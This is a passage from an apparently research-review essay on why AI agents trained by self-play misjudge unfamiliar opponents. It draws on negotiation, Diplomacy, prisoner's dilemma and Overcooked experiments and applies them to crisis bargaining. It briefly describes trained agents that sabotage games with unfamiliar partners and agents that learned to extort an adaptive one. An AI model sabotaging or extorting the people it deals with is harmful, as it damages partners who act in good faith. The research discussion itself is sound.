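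A model's stated forecast may also differ from what drives its choice. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes classifiers trained to read an opponent's strategy from the internal activity of three open-weight models. A similar method could check whether GPT-5.2's low forecasts matched what it had inferred about Claude.

### What people expect of language models

People can misjudge AI opponents too. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a guessing game for money. Three players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. If everyone reasons all the way through, everyone picks zero, but people usually pick much higher numbers because they don't expect the others to reason that far.

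The students picked 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who picked zero rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Of the 11 students who picked zero against the models, six said they expected the models to reason their way to zero and four said they expected them to cooperate, but both models picked 50.

This is the reverse of mirror imaging, because the students expected the models to be unlike other students. It was also harmless, since any number below 50, including zero, wins against two opponents who both pick 50. In a crisis, someone who wrongly expected a cooperative opponent could lose much more.

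The result calls for some caution because every student played against people before playing against the models. Some may have picked lower numbers against the models simply because they had thought about the game for longer. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the session where this was most likely, the difference between the averages was no longer statistically significant. The models were also early versions that reasoned poorly. Expecting models to cooperate may be less mistaken in general, since *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models are more inclined to cooperate than people are. But that expectation could fail badly in a particular case, as Claude's conduct in Payne's games shows.

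### Language models trained by self-play

Some researchers have trained language models by self-play and then tested them on unfamiliar opponents. These experiments match the argument's premises about training more closely than Payne's does, but they measure wins and agreements rather than forecasts of resolve.

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) used a negotiation game in which two players divide books, hats and balls. Each player values the items differently and can't see the other's values, and both get nothing if they don't agree. The researchers had copies of GPT-3.5 play 500 games, trained the model on the conversations that scored above average, and repeated this up to ten times.

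When each player kept its own score, self-play training raised the agreement rate between copies of the model from 6.8% to 96.4%. The agreement rate with people rose from 13.3% to 76.5%. It remained about 20 points lower than the rate between copies, partly because people sometimes didn't read the model's long messages to the end.

The model had mostly learned to follow the rules and stop inventing items. Liao and colleagues checked this by looking only at games that ended in agreement, and found that scores between copies still rose during training but scores with people did not. Whatever the model learned about getting better terms therefore seems to have worked only with copies, as premise 2 predicts. The failed deals with people don't show that the model misjudged their resolve, because a deal could fail either when a person misread a message or when they held out for more.

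They also trained a strictly competitive version, in which each player's reward was its own score minus the other's. That model got better at reaching agreements with its copies, but it routinely failed to reach them with people and didn't improve against GPT-4. The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games requires an equilibrium, and nothing suggests that this training had found one. Failing to agree also isn't necessarily a mistake in this version, because it gives both players zero, and any deal that gives one player more than zero gives the other less.

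*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model by self-play on three zero-sum games, then tested it against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table shows how often each version won.

| Version | Tic-tac-toe | Simplified poker | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 17.5% | 21.5% | 15.6% |
| After self-play on negotiation only | 27.7% | 16.8% | 39.1% |
| After self-play on all three games | 54.3% | 53.9% | 33.2% |
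| Ordinary instruction-tuned version | 52.7% | 48.5% | 46.2% |

Self-play more than doubled the model's success at negotiating with an unfamiliar opponent, but the model still did worse than the ordinary version, which had been tuned to follow instructions and had no self-play on these games. In tic-tac-toe and poker, the model trained by self-play on all three games did better than the ordinary version. One possible reason for the difference is that negotiating well depends more on how the other side talks and what it will accept, which is hard to learn by playing against copies. But the ordinary version may instead have had more training of other kinds.

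Other studies also found that self-play improved results against outside opponents. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) reports that self-play raised the average win rate against four such opponents by about 30% across six games. *MARSHAL* (2025) compared self-play, where the opponent changes as the learner improves, with training against a fixed expert. Training against the expert produced a narrower player that did much worse on games it hadn't trained on.

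The clearest case of harm from self-play comes from a team game in Minecraft. In *PillagerBench* (2025), a language-model agent practised against an identical copy of itself and then played built-in opponents. In one scenario, where opponents had little effect on each other, it improved from losing by 8 points to losing by 1.8 after 15 rounds of practice. In the other, where success depended heavily on the opponent's strategy, it went from winning by 3 points to losing by 5.2 after 20 rounds. The agent had specialised further against its copy, but the built-in opponents played differently.

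## Whether experience or broader training corrects the error

An agent that misjudges its opponent could avoid most of the harm by correcting the error quickly. Premise 4 is that it won't do so in time. The premise would fail if the agent could learn enough about the opponent during the encounter, or if developers trained it against so many kinds of opponent that it rarely met one unlike those it had seen.

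### When more data doesn't help

Watching an opponent for longer helps only if the rival explanations of its behaviour make different predictions. *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (Clifton, 2021) shows how they can fail to do so in the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split it that way, and if she refuses, both get nothing. In experiments, people often refuse low offers. This could be because they dislike unfair treatment, or because they want a reputation for refusing it, which would bring better offers later.

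Clifton counted any offer $s$ below 0.4 of the pot as unfair. For such an offer, the responder's payoffs are

$$u(\text{accept}) = s - F, \qquad u(\text{refuse}) = I,$$

where $F$ is how much she dislikes the unfair split and $I$ is how much she expects to gain later by refusing it. She accepts if $s$ is greater than $F + I$.

In one model of her, fairness matters most, with $F = 0.15$ and $I = 0.05$. In the other, reputation matters most, and the two numbers are swapped. Since $F + I$ is 0.2 in both, both models predict that she will refuse offers below 0.2 and accept offers above it. A proposer could watch her play a thousand such games and still not know which model is right. Models like these are called unidentifiable. Weak identifiability is the more general problem that a real agent may never see enough data to tell two models apart.

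The difference matters if the two now play a single game and both know that nothing will follow from it. A reputation is then worth nothing, so $I$ drops out and she accepts anything above $F$. An offer just over 0.15 succeeds under either model and leaves the proposer with about 0.85. An offer just over 0.05 leaves about 0.95, but it succeeds only if the reputation model is right. A proposer that gives the reputation model a probability of 0.9 expects $0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.855$ from the lower offer, slightly more than 0.85, so it makes that offer. If she actually cares about fairness, she refuses, and both get nothing.

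The proposer in this example makes the mistake only if it assigns the reputation model a probability above about 0.895, and Clifton acknowledged that he chose numbers that favoured a bad outcome. If nine in ten responders really did care mainly about reputation, the low offer would be a reasonable gamble.

But self-play could easily produce a prior this lopsided. If an agent is rewarded only for the money it wins, its copies don't object to unfairness itself, so a well-trained copy refuses an offer in order to gain later. An agent with only this experience would probably assume that a stranger refuses for the same reason.

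One more observation could show which model is correct. In a one-off game, the responder would accept an offer of 0.1 under the reputation model and refuse it under the fairness model. That test puts only a pot of money at risk, but the equivalent test in a conflict is to make a serious threat and see whether the other side fights.

Clifton suggested giving agents better priors and making sure they can weigh many explanations that fit the data equally well. The ability to weigh many explanations wouldn't have helped this proposer, which had already weighed both explanations and went wrong only because of its prior.

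### How many clashes it takes to learn

Even when the data can separate the explanations, the agent may lose a lot while learning which one is right. In the demand example from the start, the agent loses 40 in a clash, and demanding is worthwhile only if the other side yields more than 80% of the time. Copies yield 90% of the time. Suppose the agent allows a 5% chance that a stranger is a more resolved kind that yields only half the time.

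The resolved kind of opponent is five times as likely to refuse. After one clash, the agent raises the probability that it faces this kind from 5% to about 21%. The overall chance that the opponent yields is still about 82%, so the agent demands again. After a second clash the probability reaches 57% and the agent stops, having lost 80. An agent that started with a probability of one in a thousand would need four clashes in a row before it stopped, and one that started at zero would never stop.

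In a market with thousands of small deals, four failures matter little. Crises between governments are rare, and the first clash may leave the agent no later chance to use what it learned. So premise 4 is much more plausible for crises than for trade, even if the agent learns equally well in both.

Crises also give the other side reasons to hide what the agent needs to know. Clifton pointed out that agents sometimes act to keep others from inferring their private information. A responder who would accept a low offer can refuse it to look like one who wouldn't. The agent also has to consider what the responder thinks about the proposer, which multiplies the number of explanations that fit the responder's behavior.

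An agent also learns little from long periods of peaceful play, because they don't show what an opponent would do under threat. In Payne's simulated crises, Gemini badly underestimated GPT-5.2 after watching it hold back for 18 turns. Overestimating an opponent's resolve is even harder to correct, because the opponent accepts the agent's offer.

### Agents that adapt during play

Several recent experiments count against premise 4, because they produced agents that adjusted to an unfamiliar partner within a single game. The network's weights don't have to change for this to happen, because a network that takes in the history of the game so far can learn during training to act differently after different histories.

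Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, tested this in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Their agents played half of their training games against another learning agent and half against simple fixed opponents. Each fixed opponent had one probability of cooperating in the first round and four for later rounds, one for each possible result of the previous round. The agents were not told which opponent they faced, so they had to work it out from its moves.

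The agents learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers trained an agent with only the fixed opponents, it learned to recognise how each one played and switched to the best response during the game. Agents that trained only against another learner, the condition closest to self-play, ended up defecting against each other. Agents that received a description of their opponent at the start also ended up defecting, since they had no need to learn about the opponent from play. Agents acquired the skill of learning from an opponent only if their training opponents varied and they had to find out the differences for themselves.

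This skill also created a weakness. Weis and colleagues froze an adaptive agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, steering it into cooperating on unequal terms. An agent that adapts to whatever the other side does will also adapt to a pretence of stubbornness, much as flexible bargaining agents give in to a partner that insists. (When two extortionate agents then trained against each other, the pressure pushed both towards cooperation.)

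This is the adaptation experiment most relevant to premise 4, because the players' interests conflicted. But a hundred rounds gave the agents plenty of time to adapt, and a wrong guess in any one round did little harm. The fixed opponents used in training also came from the whole range of strategies that five such probabilities can describe, so an opponent of that type could hardly be unfamiliar.

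*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes a more explicit method for a version of Overcooked with two recipes and time limits. The researchers first sorted recorded play into $K$ types of partner and trained an agent to respond well to each. During a game, the agent gives each type $c$ a weight $w_c$. After every move, it measures how badly each type predicted what the partner did, $\ell_c$, and updates the weights:

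$$w_c \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\frac{w_c\,e^{-\eta \ell_c}}{\sum_k w_k\,e^{-\eta \ell_k}} + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

The first term moves weight towards the types that predicted well, at a speed set by $\eta$. The second spreads a small fraction $\alpha$ of the weight equally across all types, so that no type's weight falls to zero. This prevents the near-certainty that made the agent in the demand example slow to learn. When the researchers switched the agent's partner halfway through a game, a version without the second term kept its old guess and scored lower in the second half.

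In a study with 119 people, the adaptive agent had significantly higher team scores than two agents trained with populations of partners. It did worse than one of them when paired with simulated partners in a kitchen that divides the work rigidly, probably because it had trained with many partners who were useless there.

The agent can only shift weight among the partner types on its list. If a partner follows a strategy unlike any of them, the agent treats the partner as the nearest type it knows. That may do little harm in a kitchen, but it could lead an agent to treat a government that will fight as one that bluffs.

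### Adaptation depends on what varied in training

This kind of learning can be narrow, as a simple experiment in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Hammond, Craggs and colleagues, 2024) shows. Two players each pull one of ten levers and score 1 if they match. They then play again after seeing which lever the other pulled. Each partner always pulls one particular lever, so the agent only needs to copy that choice in the second round.

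The researchers trained an agent with five partners, who used five of the ten levers. The agent averaged 1.2 with those partners because it guessed right a fifth of the time in the first round and always matched in the second. With partners who used all ten levers, it averaged only 0.6. When an unfamiliar partner pulled lever 8, the agent didn't pull it in response, because nobody in training had pulled that lever. Copying its partner would have worked for all ten levers, but the agent had learned only five separate responses.

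Hammond and colleagues fixed this by shuffling the lever labels during training, as other-play does, but they trained the agent with a population of partners instead of a copy of itself. The agent then averaged 1.1 with everyone. In Hanabi, the same change raised scores with unfamiliar partners from 13.1 to 15.4 in one set of tests. It lowered scores with partners who relied on colour hints, because the agent had learned to avoid such hints. Relabelling can change which lever a partner pulls, such as 8 instead of 3, but it can't produce a partner who would rather not match.

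An agent can also probe its partner before committing to a convention. *ConventionPlay* (2026) describes an agent that tries to move its partner towards a more valuable convention and gives up if the partner doesn't follow. It did better than agents trained by other methods when paired with adaptive partners, and slightly worse with rigid ones. In one game, agents trained by the other methods could get stuck with an adaptive partner, each waiting for the other to commit first.

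Testing whether a partner will move is similar to measuring its resolve, but probing is safer in these games because the partner loses little and has no reason to retaliate. A government that mobilises to see whether its rival will back down may start a war.

### Training with clashing conventions

What an agent can learn during play therefore depends heavily on who it met in training. Before 2025, most work on this problem tried to widen the range of conventions. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, introduced a method called CoMeDi, which builds up a collection of conventions one at a time. Each new policy $\pi_n$ maximises

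$$J(\pi_n,\pi_n) - \alpha J(\pi_n,\pi^*) + \beta J_M(\pi_n,\pi^*),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the existing policy it works best with. The first term rewards success with its own copy, and the second penalises success with $\pi^*$, so the new policy has to solve the game in a way that clashes with those already found. A final agent then learns from the whole collection. Its implied opponent model is no longer a single copy, since it has learned what to do when a partner follows any of several conventions.

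Without the third term, policies learned what Sarkar and colleagues call handshakes. A cook might put a plate in a strange place at the start of the game. Its own copy would pick the plate up, but a partner with another convention would leave it, and the cook would then sabotage the game. Handshakes satisfied the second term without producing a new way of cooking.

The researchers prevented sabotage by starting some training games with a random mixture of partners and then switching, without notice, to the policy's own copy, so that sabotage hurt the policy's own score. In a small balancing game, policies trained without these mixed games ended 16% of their matches with another convention by stepping off the beam, compared with none for policies trained with the mixed games.

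In the Overcooked corridor kitchen, 25 people averaged 3.68 with the CoMeDi agent, compared with 2.08 with a self-play agent and 3.25 with an expert human partner. This is strong evidence that training can correct wrong expectations about conventions.

The experiment did not test resolve, because every partner wanted the same soup delivered. The sabotaging cook was the nearest thing in it to an opponent who would rather fight than give way. Sarkar and colleagues had good reason to remove that cook, since they wanted partners who acted in good faith, but someone preparing an agent for a crisis might want to keep it.

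### Staying close to human play in Diplomacy

Another approach is to make the copies themselves behave more like people. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a network to imitate moves from recorded human games. In self-play, each player $i$ then maximised

$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) - \lambda_i\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i),$$

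where $u_i$ is its expected score, $\tau_i$ is the imitation policy, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far its own policy departs from $\tau_i$. A player with a large $\lambda$ plays much as people do, while a player with a small $\lambda$ plays to win. The researchers' method, DiL-piKL, draws $\lambda$ from a range of values, so the agent expects opponents who follow human habits to different degrees.

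The agent plays with a low $\lambda$ but assumes that the others don't know this. Unlike an ordinary self-play agent, it therefore allows for the others being wrong about it. In hypergame terms, this moves it some way from the first level towards the second.

The researchers trained two such agents, called Diplodocus, and entered them in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, all anonymous. The table gives each agent's average score and its rank among the 43 participants who played at least five games. An equal share among seven players would be 14.3%.

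| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play, held closer to human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play, held less closely to human play | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to the imitation policy | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% | 32 |

The standard error on most of these scores is 4 points, so the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people or than BRBot, as the researchers acknowledged. But the gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three standard errors. DORA's result was mediocre, so its self-play training seems to have led to missed opportunities with people more than to heavy losses.

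An agent that started from the imitation network still drifted away from human moves when it trained by self-play without the penalty. It averaged 15% against a mixed population of other agents, compared with 28% and 29% for the two Diplodocus agents.

The penalty preserves how people played in the recorded games, including how readily they retaliated or backed down. Unlike CoMeDi, DiL-piKL therefore bases its model of opponents' willingness to fight on evidence about people. But that evidence comes from an online board game, where players risk only losing the game by fighting to the end.

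### Many kitchens and many partners

Self-play can produce agents that work well with unfamiliar partners if the training environments vary enough. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained agents only with copies of themselves but across a vast range of generated kitchens. In five standard kitchens they had never seen, these agents did better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained in those kitchens. In 100 other new kitchens, agents trained by two leading single-kitchen methods scored zero.

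An agent trained in a single kitchen can rely on its copy taking a particular route past a counter. When the layout changes, the copy's route changes too, so the agent has to rely on more general regularities, such as a partner's need for room to pass. Training in varied kitchens also gets an agent used to unusual situations, which Gessler and colleagues had identified as the main cause of failure in ordinary Overcooked.

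When 80 people played with these agents in two of the kitchens, the agents scored higher than population-trained ones but lower than the best specialised method. People still rated them the most adaptable and least frustrating. The agents collided with people less often and tended to get out of the way, even when this reduced the score. This is pleasant in a kitchen, but in a dispute, an opponent who notices that an agent always steps aside can take advantage of its low resolve.

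In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that varied surroundings don't always prevent private conventions. In their foraging game, two agents have to meet at one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained with Jha and colleagues' method coped well when the goals moved but did worse with an unfamiliar partner. When both the goals and the partner were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' method, which varies both.

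For that method, the researchers trained six partners by self-play across many kitchens and saved early, middle and late versions of each. They then trained a final agent with these versions, again across many kitchens. The agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like after each move, which it couldn't do well without some idea of what its partner would do. In games with 73 people, it scored significantly higher than agents trained by five other methods, including CoMeDi and training across kitchens alone.

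Zhang and colleagues then used a simple classifier to identify, from the agent's internal activity, whether its partner was an early, middle or late version. The classifier became more accurate as the game went on. The agent also acted on this information. It added its onion to the nearest pot and left the partner to finish the job when the partner was skilled, but was more likely to complete another pot itself when the partner was unskilled.

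The agent revised its estimate of a stranger's skill, but skill probably matters least for resolve. Zhang and colleagues noted that it tracked a partner's broad skill level rather than specific intentions. Its training partners differed in skill and convention but all pursued the same reward, so it had no reason to look for differences in values.

### Training with partners who want something else

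Hidden-Utility Self-Play, the method whose agent learned to help with tomato soup, goes further by giving training partners different rewards. Yu and colleagues proved that for any fixed strategy a person might follow, some hidden reward would make it an equilibrium strategy. A developer who varied the reward widely enough could therefore, in principle, produce partners that follow every such strategy.

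The proof covers only people whose strategy stays the same whatever the agent does. An opponent in a crisis usually responds to threats, and the agent needs to know how it will respond.

The method also has Clifton's problem. Yu and colleagues found that many different rewards led to nearly the same behaviour, so they kept only partners that behaved differently. This was sensible for cooking, since the final agent did worse in two of the three kitchens they tested when they kept the duplicates. But two partners that behave alike in the training kitchen may have different rewards and could behave very differently elsewhere, as the two kinds of responder did in the one-off game. To prepare an agent for that, a developer would need to vary the situation as well as the reward, so that different rewards could lead to different behaviour.

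None of these kitchen experiments varied how much a partner would sacrifice to get its way. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that a shared objective removes the tension that makes cooperation difficult. It recommends training agents in mixed-motive games, and says this would take little work because the software already exists. In the demand model, training with varied losses from fighting reduced the number of fights, but the size of the reduction depended on the range of losses the developer chose.

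### Who chooses the opponents

Human data can supply a realistic range of human opponents, but it is little help in predicting how unfamiliar AI systems will behave. An AI negotiator might have no fear of death or public disgrace, and its developer might have given it goals that no human player ever had. In the earlier Diplomacy experiments, the agent that started from human games did well among agents built on human play but badly among DORAs. Diplodocus did well against other agents in 2022, but most of those agents had also learned from human games.

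Where no data exists, researchers have to decide which opponents to include in training. Yu and colleagues had to list the events their partners might care about, and Weis and colleagues chose opponents that remember one round. These choices were reasonable for kitchen tasks and simple games. Choosing opponents to train an agent for a crisis would amount to theorizing about the goals that other governments and their AI systems might have.

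Developers can let a program make part of the choice of training partners. *ROTATE* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly generates new partners with which the agent does much worse than it could, then trains the agent with them. The method matched or beat earlier ones in tests that included imitations of human players, and it finds weaknesses that a designer might not have thought of. But it searches only within the game it is given, so someone must still decide what moves exist and what each outcome is worth to each side.

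Even if the agent no longer assumes that strangers are copies of itself, its developers may have repeated the analyst's original mistake by assuming that every opponent weighs costs roughly as they would. A developer who had never imagined a leader more afraid of his own generals than of a foreign war would leave that leader out of the training set. The agent would then be no better prepared for him than the American estimators were in 1962, and it might also be more confident because it had done well against every opponent in training.

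Developers could ask people with other backgrounds to propose opponents. This would probably help, but it may not be enough, since Kent's Soviet specialists served much the same purpose and didn't prevent the error of 1962.
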